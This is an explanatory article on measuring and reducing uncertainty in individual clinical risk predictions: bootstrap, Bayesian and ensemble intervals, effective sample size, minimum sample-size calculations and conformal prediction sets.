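Riley and colleagues applied the bootstrap to GUSTO-I, a dataset of heart attack patients. They trained a lasso logistic regression with eight candidate predictors on all 40,830 patients (2,851 deaths) and then on a random 500 of them (35 deaths). For each training set, they built 10,000 bootstrap models and compared the intervals for the same five people.

The model trained on 500 patients estimated one person's risk of dying within a month at 0.24, with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. The person's risk could therefore be fairly low or greater than 50%. Riley and colleagues conclude that this model could not inform decisions for some individuals. The model trained on the full dataset was far more stable.

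The multiverse paper reports a similar experiment with 500 bootstrap models for each training set. For a person with an original risk of 0.2, the bootstrap risks ranged from about 0 to 0.8 when the training set had 500 patients, and from 0.15 to 0.25 when it had 40,830. The average MAPE was 0.023 in the small sample and 0.0028 in the full one. The AUROC did not reflect this difference, since it was 0.82 for the small-sample model and 0.80 for the full-sample model. Both AUROCs were calculated on the training patients, which inflates the small-sample figure more.

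### Where the bootstrap goes wrong

Riley and Collins prefer to describe their bootstrap ranges as a measure of the model's instability rather than as confidence intervals. A confidence interval implies that some true value probably lies inside it, and they doubt that a patient's true risk is a workable idea when no fitted model is true. Two years later, Riley and colleagues were less strict and used "uncertainty interval" for the same calculation.

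The distinction matters most for penalised models. Every bootstrap lasso shrinks its coefficients, so the bootstrap risks can be close to one another and still lie too near the average risk. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) studies this problem for coefficients rather than patients' risks and finds that bootstrap intervals contain the correct values less often as the number of predictors grows. But the bootstrap can still be better than ignoring the penalty. In *Model-based bootstrap inference for Cox models after Lasso selection* (2026), which studies models of survival time, a bootstrap gave more accurate intervals for the coefficients in many settings than a standard formula applied after the lasso chose the predictors. The two methods generally gave more similar results as the sample grew.

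Statisticians have proved that the bootstrap works in large samples for many standard methods, but those proofs do not cover many machine-learning models, especially ones built from trees. To test how much this matters, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, took the predictors of 2,812 GUSTO-I patients and simulated new outcomes from a fitted model. This let them measure how much each patient's estimated risk actually varied between datasets. The ordinary bootstrap was close to correct for an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, but it greatly understated the uncertainty of random forests and overstated that of neural networks.

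A parametric bootstrap was more accurate for all five types of model in the study. It keeps the patients and their predictors, generates new outcomes from the fitted model's risks, and trains a new model on those outcomes. However, the simulation suited this method because its outcomes came from a model of the type being tested. With real data, any errors in the fitted model also carry over into the bootstrap. Conformal methods have a formal guarantee for almost any model, but it applies to sets or ranges of outcomes, not to a patient's risk.

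Any of these methods can give a misleading interval if the model is poorly calibrated. Suppose risk rises steeply after the age of 80, but a developer fits a straight line for age, using a million patients. The bootstrap models will all have nearly the same straight line, so the interval for an 85-year-old will be very narrow but centred on the wrong risk. Riley and colleagues therefore advise developers to check and correct calibration while they build the model.

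Computing time also limits the bootstrap. A thousand bootstrap samples multiply the training time by a thousand, and tenfold cross-validation within each sample multiplies it by roughly ten again. This is manageable for a small regression but can take too long for a large neural network. Thomassen and colleagues, who studied the bootstrap, tuned each model once and kept the settings fixed throughout their simulations because repeating the tuning would have taken too long.

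### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible different coefficients are before the developer sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the updated distribution. The software draws thousands of sets of coefficients from the posterior and calculates the patient's risk with each set. The middle 95% of these risks is a 95% credible interval. A prior that favours small coefficients shrinks the estimates as a penalty would, so shrinkage is built into the analysis.

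In *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the records of 8,439 people with cancer, with 760 variables per person. They predicted whether a patient would have an emergency visit or hospital admission within 30 days of starting chemotherapy, as 15.5% did. The best Bayesian model had an AUROC of 0.807, against 0.806 for an ordinary lasso, so it provided intervals without ranking patients by risk any less accurately. With a decision threshold at a risk of 0.16, the 95% credible interval lay entirely on one side of the threshold for 54% of patients.

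The model's predictions were less certain for Black patients. Their median uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of a patient's posterior risks, was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for Asian patients and 3.9 for white patients. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that this may be because the whole dataset included only 233 Black patients. They argue that uncertainty should not differ by race in this way, and note that a single risk estimate for each patient would not have shown the difference.

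Small numbers may only partly explain why the standard deviation was larger for Black patients than for white patients. On the risk scale, the standard deviation is roughly SE(z) × p(1 − p), so it rises as the risk approaches 0.5, even when the coefficients are equally well estimated. The outcome occurred in 22% of Black patients and 14% of white patients. That difference alone would make the standard deviation about 40% larger for a typical Black patient, and the observed difference was 67%. The results by type and stage of cancer are consistent with this explanation. Uncertainty was lowest for prostate cancer, where only 12 of 569 patients had the outcome. It was higher for stage IV cancer than for earlier stages, although stage IV patients were the largest group.

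Credible intervals depend on the prior and on how they are computed. Fanconi and colleagues fitted two models with the same sampling algorithm but different priors. One used a Laplace prior, the Bayesian counterpart of the lasso penalty, and the other used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most coefficients close to zero but lets a few stay large. The AUROC was 0.769 with the Laplace prior and 0.807 with the horseshoe, and for three example patients the Laplace model also gave wider risk distributions. A third model replaced sampling with variational inference, a faster approximation to the posterior. It often overestimated the risk, and for the example patients most of the probability lay near a risk of 0 or 1.

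Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that no measurement of "true" uncertainty exists to check such results against. They also bootstrapped the ordinary lasso and found its predictions comparable to those of the horseshoe model, so a developer who distrusts priors has an alternative.

### Ensembles and dropout

Because neural networks are slow to train, developers often replace a full bootstrap with methods that need less computation. One is the deep ensemble, a small group of networks, often five or ten, trained on the same patients from different random seeds. The average of their outputs is the estimated risk, and the spread of the outputs is the measure of uncertainty.

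The spread of a deep ensemble's predictions reflects the effect of the seed. It does not reflect the effect of having recruited different patients, which an interval for estimation uncertainty is meant to cover. Miller and Blume describe the variation from seeds as comparable to the variation from resampling the patients, so the ensemble can still reveal a substantial part of a network's instability.

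Training each network on its own bootstrap sample includes both sources of variation, and averaging the results is known as bagging. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained 200 such networks on each of three clinical datasets. In GUSTO-I, the risks from a single conventionally trained network differed from the median of the 200 by 0.059 on average. When they trained another network with a penalty for departing from the bootstrap networks' predictions, the difference fell to 0.019 with no substantive change in AUROC. One network can therefore approximate the centre of an ensemble, but because all 200 bootstrap networks came from the same dataset, the result does not show how much its predictions would change if the developer had recruited other patients.

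The average prediction of 200 networks is more stable than the prediction of any one network, so the spread among the 200 predictions reflects how unreliable a single network would have been and can overstate the instability of the average.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by switching off a randomly chosen share of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same patient through the network perhaps a hundred times, and treat the variation in the outputs as uncertainty. The method takes little computation, but the interval's width depends partly on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses. An interval for estimation uncertainty should narrow as the training set grows, but this one may not if that share stays fixed.

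### Effective sample size

Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues proposed a way to restate a patient's uncertainty as a number of similar patients. Suppose a doctor had no model but knew the outcomes of n people with exactly this patient's predictor values. The proportion who had the outcome would estimate the risk with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The effective sample size is the n that makes this variance equal to the variance of the model's estimate:

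n = p(1 − p) / Var(estimated risk)

For logistic regression, a patient's effective sample size is approximately 1 / [SE(z)² × p(1 − p)]. The patient with a risk of 0.24 and an SE(z) of 0.65 has an effective sample size of about 13, which would rise to about 1,040 with 80 times as much data. The 54-year-old in the CRASH example has an effective sample size of about 77, although the trial had 10,008 patients.

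In a subset of GUSTO-I with 1,214 patients, 28 arrived at hospital in shock. In a logistic regression with age and shock as predictors, the effective sample sizes for those 28 ranged from 22 to 56. Telling such a patient that the estimate comes from a study of 1,214 people would overstate the evidence behind it. Leaving shock out of the model would greatly increase these patients' effective sample sizes, but the model would then treat them like everyone else of their age, even though shock is a strong predictor of death.

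In the 2025 paper, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues extended the measure to machine learning by taking the variance from a parametric bootstrap. They trained five models with the same 15 candidate predictors on 23,034 American patients from GUSTO-I.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
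| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

On patients from other countries, all five models had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 and a calibration slope between 0.96 and 1.04. A developer could have picked any of them by those measures, but the random forest's estimate for a typical patient was no more certain than an average of four people's outcomes. The researchers left the forest at its default settings to save time. In Riley and Collins's work, limiting the depth of the trees made a random forest much more stable, so the figure of 4 may reflect those settings more than random forests in general.

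The highest effective sample size for logistic regression exceeds the number of patients in the dataset. This happens when the estimated risk is close to 0 or 1, because the estimate then has a very small variance. A young patient can have a larger effective sample size than a patient of average age, even if the dataset contains few people that young. The calculation assumes that the model is correct, which is hardest to check where the model extrapolates. It also defines similar patients using only the model's predictors. If sex is not one of them, an estimate for a woman could have a large effective sample size but be based almost entirely on data from men.

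### What the developer has to release

A model's published coefficients are enough to calculate a new patient's risk, but not a confidence interval for that risk. For an unpenalised regression, calculating the interval also requires the covariance matrix of the coefficients. For a model with an intercept and eight other coefficients, this matrix contains nine variances and 36 distinct covariances, which would fit in a paper's appendix.

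To compute a bootstrap interval, users need the bootstrap models. A thousand regressions with nine coefficients each contain 9,000 numbers. The larger of Miller and Blume's simulated networks had 33,841 weights, so 200 copies would contain almost 7 million, which is still a manageable file. Thomassen and colleagues propose that developers save only the parts of each bootstrap model needed for prediction and distribute the collection with the main model. The equivalent for a Bayesian model is a file of posterior draws.

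A developer could instead share the development dataset and code so that others could recalculate everything. Privacy law often prevents sharing the data. Fanconi and colleagues, for example, published their code but could not publish the patients' records.

Most developers release none of these things, according to Riley and colleagues. Researchers who evaluate such a model on new patients can still draw a calibration curve, which plots the observed frequency of the outcome against the estimated risk, with a confidence band around it. In one evaluation of a breast cancer model, the band at an estimated risk of 0.8 ran from 0.78 to 1.00, so between 78 and 100 of every 100 women with that estimate might have a recurrence within five years. At an estimated risk of 0.2, the band ran from about 0.25 to 0.45. Because it did not include 0.2, the model may have been miscalibrated for those women.

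The band tests the model against real outcomes, which intervals calculated from the development dataset cannot do. But it applies to everyone with the same estimated risk, so two women with an estimate of 0.2 get the same range even if the development dataset contained thousands of patients like one of them and almost none like the other.

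## How many patients are needed for stable individual risks

Training a model on more patients makes each patient's estimated risk more stable, whereas an uncertainty interval only shows how unstable it is. Barreñada and colleagues built the same ovarian cancer model 100 times, each time on a different random sample. With 400 patients per sample, the range containing 95% of a new patient's estimated risks was 0.22 wide on average. With 10,000 patients it was 0.04 wide, close to the fivefold narrowing expected from 25 times as many patients. Decisions also became more consistent with larger samples. If doctors recommended surgery at a risk of 0.1 or higher, an average of 6% of the models trained on 400 patients would disagree with the majority about a patient, compared with 1% of those trained on 10,000.

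Developers have long followed a rule of thumb that a study needs at least ten events (patients with the outcome) for each predictor. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, trace the rule to simulations from the 1990s that mainly examined the accuracy of coefficients rather than risks. For models of yes/no outcomes, they recommend doing four calculations and using the largest result as the minimum sample size.

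### The standard criteria

| What the developer limits | Usual target | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the overall risk | At most 0.05 | The average of the estimated risks |
| Average error across patients | At most 0.05 | The typical distance between estimated and true risks |
| Overfitting | Expected shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | The spread of the risks, and so the calibration slope |
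| Optimism about the model's fit | At most 0.05 | A realistic view of how well the model predicts |

The first calculation uses the standard error of a proportion. If the overall risk is p, a margin of error of 0.05 requires

n = (1.96 / 0.05)² × p(1 − p)

For an overall risk of 0.5, the first calculation gives 1,536.6 × 0.25, or 385 patients, and for a risk of 0.1 it gives 139. The second calculation depends mostly on the number of predictors and how common the outcome is. With ten coefficients and an overall risk of 0.3, it gives 461 patients.

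The overfitting criterion usually requires the most patients. Its formula is

n = P / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

P is the number of candidate coefficients, so a predictor with three categories, such as tumour grade, counts as two. S is the target shrinkage factor, roughly the calibration slope to expect in new patients. R² is the Cox-Snell R², which measures how strongly the predictors are associated with the outcome. The developer has to guess it in advance.

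With ten coefficients, an R² of 0.2 and a target S of 0.9, R²/S is 0.222 and ln(1 − 0.222) is −0.2513. Multiplying this by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.02513. The required sample size is 10/0.02513, or about 398 patients.

The formula is van Houwelingen and le Cessie's S = (χ² − df)/χ², rearranged. With ten coefficients, S reaches 0.9 when χ² is 100. The 0.2513 is what each patient adds to χ² on average, so the developer needs 100/0.2513 patients, which is again 398. If R² were only 0.1, each patient would add less than half as much, and the developer would need 849 patients.

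The maximum R² for a yes/no outcome is 0.75 when half the patients have the outcome, 0.48 when 10% do and 0.11 when 1% do, so models of rare outcomes usually need more patients. Developers can calculate an expected R² from the AUROC of an earlier model, or assume 15% of the maximum. In simulations with ten useful predictors, *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* found the 15% assumption cautious, because the finished models had a higher R² than assumed in all 500 repetitions.

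Riley and colleagues' examples show why a fixed number of events per predictor fails. A model of pre-eclampsia with 30 coefficients would need 5,249 women, or 8.75 events per coefficient, if about 5% of pregnancies were affected, as in their example. A model of recurrent blood clots, also with 30 coefficients, would need 5,143 people, or 23.1 events per coefficient. Their free software, pmsampsize, performs all the calculations except the one for average error. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* used it to calculate a minimum of 12,196 deliveries for a planned 118-coefficient model of adverse pregnancy outcomes. The researchers had 13,360.

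### Why the minimum protects averages

These criteria all describe the patients as a group. The first targets the average risk, and the third targets the calibration slope, a single number that summarises the spread of everyone's risks. An individual's risk depends on their own combination of coefficients, so errors that cancel out across a population can remain for one person. A small average error can also hide large errors for a few people. In Riley and Collins's simulation, 385 patients were enough to estimate the overall risk, but individual risks were still very unstable.

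*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calculates how uncertain individual risks would be in a model of acute kidney injury in intensive care. With nine predictors, an AUROC of 0.78 and an overall risk of 17%, the standard minimum is 511 patients. At that size, the 95% uncertainty intervals would be 0.17 wide on average and up to 0.81 wide for some patients. A typical patient with a true risk of 0.2 would have an interval from about 0.1 to 0.4. With the 20,413 patients the researchers actually had, the average width would be 0.027.

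### Choosing a sample size from the intervals

They calculated these widths without training a model. Their method starts from the covariance matrix C, which gives a patient's standard error through SE(z) = √(xᵀCx). For logistic regression, C splits into two parts:

C = I⁻¹ / n

Here n is the sample size and I is Fisher's unit information matrix, the average amount of information that one patient provides about the coefficients. It depends on the mix of patients and their risks but not on how many there are. A developer can therefore calculate it once and then find the interval for any patient at any sample size. Rearranging gives the number of patients needed for a chosen standard error:

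n = xᵀI⁻¹x / SE(z)²

In practice the developer follows five steps:

1. List the core predictors, including characteristics such as ethnicity that matter for fairness.
2. Describe how those predictors occur together in the population, using real or simulated data.
3. Write down a plausible model, ideally one that already exists.
4. Calculate the unit information matrix.
5. Compare the intervals at different sample sizes, or set a maximum width and solve for n.

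Riley and colleagues apply this to an existing model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes. Its three yes/no predictors are loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. About 6% of people develop an ulcer within two years. The standard minimum sample size is 453 patients. People with all three predictors have a risk of 0.49 but make up only 2.1% of the population, so that sample would include nine or ten of them. The interval around their risk would run from 0.28 to 0.70.

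That interval implies an SE(z) of about 0.46, so xᵀI⁻¹x is about 453 × 0.46², or roughly 95. An interval 0.1 wide requires an SE(z) of about 0.10, and dividing 95 by 0.10² gives more than 9,000 patients. The researchers' software, pmstabilityss, calculates that 9,126 patients are needed to keep everyone's interval no wider than 0.1.

Few studies could recruit that many patients, and the treatment decision may not require it. The developers of the foot ulcer model suggested preventive treatment at a risk of about 6%. The whole interval from 0.28 to 0.70 is far above that threshold, and Riley and colleagues conclude that 453 patients would be enough. If the threshold were 20% because treatment was expensive or had side effects, they would worry about people with a risk of 0.13, whose only predictor is a previous ulcer or amputation. Narrowing that group's interval to a width of 0.15 would take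 1,224 patients. No realistic sample would show which side of the threshold people are on if their true risk is very close to it.

The method also shows which patients would get the least certain risk estimates. When the researchers added ethnicity to the kidney injury model, the standard minimum rose to 795 patients, of whom about 20 would be Asian. The average interval would be 0.35 wide for Asian patients and 0.13 for white patients, but the overall average of 0.17 would hide this difference. Without ethnicity in the model, the average widths were the same for both groups. Equal widths do not prove that the risks are equally accurate, because a model without ethnicity assumes that it makes no difference once the other predictors are known.

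All these figures depend on the model assumed in the third step. For kidney injury, earlier papers had not reported their coefficients well, so Riley and colleagues gave every predictor the same weight, which they call a potentially strong assumption. The theory also assumes unpenalised logistic regression with a fixed list of predictors, so developers who try out further predictors usually need more patients than it suggests. Riley and colleagues have since extended the method to outcomes that occur over time, and Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) extended it to continuous outcomes such as blood pressure.

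### The chance of getting a good model

The standard minimum sample size sets the expected calibration slope at 0.9 but does not limit how much the slope varies between datasets, so it offers less protection than it seems to, even for the population as a whole. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, propose a different target, the probability of acceptable performance. For example, a developer could require an 80% chance that the slope will be between 0.85 and 1.15.

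In simulations of models with an AUROC of 0.7 and an outcome that affects 10% of patients, each model was developed with enough patients for a typical calibration slope of 0.9. With 12 predictors, 73% of the slopes were in the acceptable range, but with four predictors, only 54% were. Raising the 54% to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients. Models with 18 or more predictors needed similar numbers of patients to reach a typical slope of 0.9 and to get 80% of slopes in the acceptable range.

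The smallest models are the least reliable because the shrinkage formula gives them the smallest samples. The formula makes the sample size proportional to the number of coefficients, which means about 1,900 patients for ten predictors but only about 750 for four. The typical slope is the same in both cases, but it varies more between datasets when the datasets are smaller.

Pavlou and colleagues tested the new target on 16,679 people who had heart valve surgery, 7% of whom died in hospital. For 11 predictors, the usual target required 2,250 patients and the new one 2,740. When they drew 200 training samples of each size, both calculations performed as expected.

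The shrinkage formula gives sample sizes that are too small for models with a high AUROC. Developers may need to add 20%, 50% or 100% more patients at an AUROC of 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9, respectively. For example, with ten predictors, an AUROC of 0.9 and an outcome that affects half of patients, the formula gives 150 patients, but models trained on that many had a typical calibration slope of 0.76. Pavlou and colleagues correct most of the error by entering a lower AUROC into the formula. In this example, the correction doubles the sample to 300 and raises the slope to 0.88.

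Penalisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients, is a poor substitute for these extra patients. With six predictors and the usual minimum sample size, it raised the chance of an acceptable calibration slope only from 60% to 65%. Pavlou and colleagues advise developers to calculate the sample size as if they would not use penalisation, and then to use it anyway unless the model has very few predictors.

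A good chance of an acceptable calibration slope does not guarantee narrow intervals for individuals. Researchers can apply the same approach to one person's risk by requiring a low probability that someone whose true risk is below a treatment threshold will get an estimate above it.

### Machine learning needs more data

Random forests and neural networks can fit curves and interactions that a simple regression leaves out, so they have more to estimate from the same predictors. In their 2020 guidance, Riley and colleagues cite simulations in which machine-learning methods could need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, and some were still unstable with over 200 events per predictor.

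*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formulas with simulation, which works for any type of model. The developer specifies a reference model, uses it to generate outcomes for a large population, and trains perhaps 1,000 models on separate samples of the planned size. Comparing these models with the reference model shows how much performance is lost because the sample is limited.

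The example uses nine predictors to predict complications in women with pre-eclampsia. The reference model has an AUROC of 0.76, and the standard minimum sample size is 456 women. The table shows the results at that size.

| Method | Average interval width | Average calibration slope | Chance of a slope from 0.85 to 1.15 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.89 | 57% | 0.75 |
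| Lasso | 0.24 | 0.99 | 75% | 0.74 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 0.24 | 1.00 | 70% | 0.74 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.21 | 1.63 | 0% | 0.72 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0% | 0.67 |

The forest with shallow trees has the narrowest intervals, but its slope of 1.63 means its risks are too close to the average. They differ from the true risks by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lasso. A developer who chose a method by interval width alone would pick this forest, even though its risks are consistently wrong. Bayesian ridge regression would need data from about 1,000 women to raise its chance of an acceptable slope to 90%.

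The comparison favours regression because the outcomes came from a logistic regression and contained no interactions for the trees to capture. The researchers also used fixed settings for the trees, and changing the depth made a large difference. The results therefore do not give a general ratio between the numbers of patients the methods need. *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* notes that the field has no established calculation for machine learning.

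Some developers apply the regression formula anyway. *Integration of digital physicalomics and dual-fluid metabolomics flux ratios*, a study of diabetic kidney disease, used it to justify a sample of 282 patients for selecting predictors with a random forest. The study reports a minimum of 255 patients for 15 candidate predictors and an R² of 0.25. With those inputs and a shrinkage factor of 0.9, the formula gives a minimum of 461, even for a regression.

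### How often published models meet the minimum

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, reviewed 119 logistic regression models published in July 2020. Only nine of the studies justified their sample size. For 94 studies, the reviewers could calculate the standard minimum sample size, and 69 (73%) fell below it. About a quarter of the 94 had too few patients even to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05. The median minimum was 971 patients, and the median study fell 387 patients short of its minimum.

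The studies' AUROCs did not reveal this, since the median was 0.83 for studies below the minimum and 0.84 for those that met it. The review may also understate the shortfall, because it calculated each minimum using the AUROC that the study reported. For 21 of the 94 studies, the only AUROC available was measured on the patients used to train the model. Such AUROCs tend to be too high, which makes the calculated minimum too low.

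Cancer studies often used fewer events per predictor for machine-learning models than for regression models, although machine-learning models probably needed more. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* examined 152 models from 62 publications. The median was 8 events per predictor for regression models, 3.4 for machine-learning models, and 1.7 for ensembles, which combine several models.

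### When there are too few patients

If a country has 100 new cases of a disease each year, a study that recruits every patient will take about four years to reach 398 patients and about 91 years to reach 9,126. Developers of models for rare diseases, or for small groups within a common disease, need another way to reduce the uncertainty.

Developers can reduce the minimum sample size by using fewer predictors. In the 2020 guidance, cutting the pre-eclampsia model from 30 coefficients to 20 reduces the minimum from 5,249 women to 3,500, assuming the ten dropped coefficients added nothing. If cutting a model from ten coefficients to five also lowers R² from 0.2 to 0.1, the minimum rises from 398 to 425. Developers should therefore drop only weak predictors, and identify them from earlier research rather than from the new data.

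Pooling data from several hospitals or countries adds patients without dropping predictors. The foot ulcer model, for example, used data from five cohort studies. Pooling is especially useful for small groups, such as the 508 Asian patients among the 20,413 in the kidney injury dataset, which came from one Boston hospital. But pooling does not remove the uncertainty caused by differences between hospitals.

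Updating an existing model takes the least new data. If only the average risk is wrong, the developer can re-estimate the intercept and keep the other coefficients, with only enough patients to meet the first criterion. If the risks are also too extreme, the developer can multiply all the old coefficients by one constant. For an outcome that affects 10% of patients and an AUROC of 0.7, the shrinkage formula gives 1,880 patients for ten new coefficients but only 188 for one constant.

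A constant estimated from only 188 patients would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.34 under Pavlou and colleagues' approximation for the variance of a calibration slope. If the old coefficients were already correct, the update could plausibly multiply them by anything from 0.3 to 1.7. Multiplying them all by the same constant also leaves errors in their relative sizes uncorrected, so an interval based only on the new data would be too narrow.

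In *Harnessing uncertainty in clinical prediction models using Stata*, Ensor recommends working in stages. The developer trains a preliminary model, bootstraps it, and uses pmstabilityss to calculate how many more patients are needed. In Ensor's example, a patient with an estimated risk of 25% could have had a risk anywhere from 0% to 82.5%. If more data cannot make a model reasonably stable, Ensor advises developers to reconsider whether to use it.

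## Prediction sets and models that decline to answer

Abandoning an unstable model is drastic if it works well enough for most patients. The model could instead return several possible diagnoses when the evidence doesn't favour one, or give no prediction for the patients it handles worst. Both approaches need a cutoff for acceptable uncertainty. Conformal prediction sets this cutoff by checking the model against patients with known diagnoses. Its mathematical guarantee holds even for a badly overconfident model, but covers less than many users assume.

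### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a finished model and a group of patients who were not in the development dataset. Researchers call this group the calibration set, although the method does not make a model's estimated risks match observed frequencies. The procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) has four steps:

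1. Run the finished model on n calibration patients with known diagnoses.
2. Give each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score indicates a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the developer will accept. This score is the cutoff, q.
4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

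Suppose a model distinguishes five kinds of ovarian tumour, and the developer has 99 calibration patients and wants 90% coverage, so that 90% of the sets should contain the true diagnosis. Then q is the 90th-lowest score (100 × 0.9 = 90). If q is 0.70, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A woman with probabilities of 0.45 for a borderline tumour, 0.35 for an early invasive one and 0.20 for the other three combined gets the set "borderline or early invasive". A woman with a probability of 0.92 for a benign tumour gets "benign" alone.

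The 90% comes from ranking the new patient's score for her true diagnosis together with the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 patients come from the same population, her score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains her true diagnosis.

The coverage guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are wrong, but a poor model produces less useful sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise would give valid sets, though these would be long, random lists of diagnoses.

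This also protects the sets from a common form of overconfidence. Suppose a model for a yes/no diagnosis exaggerates every patient's log odds by a factor of 1.5. The scores keep the same order and the cutoff shifts with them, so every patient gets the same set as from a correctly scaled model, although the estimated risks remain too extreme.

### Yes/no diagnoses and longer lists

For a yes/no diagnosis, the procedure reduces to two cutoffs on the estimated risk. With q at 0.70, the prediction set is "no cancer" for risks below 0.30, "cancer" for risks above 0.70, and "cancer or no cancer" for risks in between. A doctor who sees only the set can't tell a risk of 0.31 from one of 0.69.

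An accurate model can also return an empty set. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained neural networks to recognise tumour tissue in pathology images with 97.6% accuracy. At 90% coverage, the simple score would put q below 0.5 for such a model, so an image with a probability near 0.5 would get neither label. Mehrtens and colleagues used a variant that always returns at least one label.

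Rare outcomes cause a more serious problem. In GUSTO-I, where about 7% of the heart attack patients died, a model that returned "survives" for everyone would have 93% coverage, above a 90% target, but would miss every death.

When many diagnoses are possible, a prediction set resembles the lists doctors already use. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a skin lesion for which a model's best guess is basal cell carcinoma, with a probability of 0.51. A prediction set might add squamous cell carcinoma (0.27) and seborrheic keratosis (0.13).

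They used adaptive prediction sets, which replace the simple score with a running total. For each calibration patient, the software adds up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis downwards and stops at the true one. If the true diagnosis in the example were squamous cell carcinoma, the score would be 0.51 + 0.27, or 0.78. For a new patient, the software adds diagnoses in the same order until their total probability reaches the cutoff. An overconfident model might have a cutoff of 0.97 at 90% coverage, so its sets would include more diagnoses than its probabilities seem to require. The simple score gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates prefer the adaptive version because the simple one tends to miss the true diagnosis too often in difficult groups of patients.

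A prediction set is of little use if the diagnoses in it require different treatment. In Lu and colleagues' example, the first two diagnoses are cancers and the third is benign. Mehrtens and colleagues checked for this problem in a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types. When they grouped the types as benign or malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most of the sets contained both.

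Lu and colleagues also tested prediction sets on photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. At 90% coverage, the sets for malignant lesions usually contained the right diagnosis. But for every skin type, at most about one in five non-malignant lesions got a set that excluded all 11 malignant conditions, so a doctor could seldom use these sets to rule out cancer.

Long sets are a general weakness of the method. MIT's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* (2025) describes shortening them by cropping, flipping or enlarging each image, running the model on every version and combining the predictions. On standard image collections, this made the sets 10% to 30% smaller without weakening the guarantee. It also addresses the problem that rotating an image slightly could produce an entirely different set.

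### What the guarantee covers

For n calibration patients, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are tied. With 99 patients and an α of 0.1, the probability lies between 90% and 91%.

The coverage guarantee is an average over new patients and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. It also requires the new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference. Patients at another hospital may not be exchangeable, and Mehrtens and colleagues' prediction sets for pathology slides lost their coverage on slides from clinics outside the training data.

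The coverage guarantee applies to a fixed model, so it does not reflect the instability that a bootstrap interval measures. Two models trained on different samples of 100 patients could both reach 90% coverage and still return different sets for the same person. The sets also do not distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to a lack of data. A patient with an estimated risk of 0.5 gets "yes or no" whether the estimate comes from thousands of similar people or very few.

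### Fifty calibration patients or a thousand

A small calibration set may not be enough, even though the formula holds for any n. A hospital would typically calibrate a model once and then use it on thousands of patients. If the calibration patients happen to be unusually easy to diagnose, q will be too low, and the sets will miss too many diagnoses for as long as the hospital keeps that cutoff.

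Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage that results from a single calibration set. It is a beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l)

Here l is (n + 1)α, rounded down. With 50 patients and a 90% target, l is 5 and the distribution is Beta(46, 5), which has a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The table gives results for other sample sizes.

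| Calibration patients | Average coverage | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 | Almost none |

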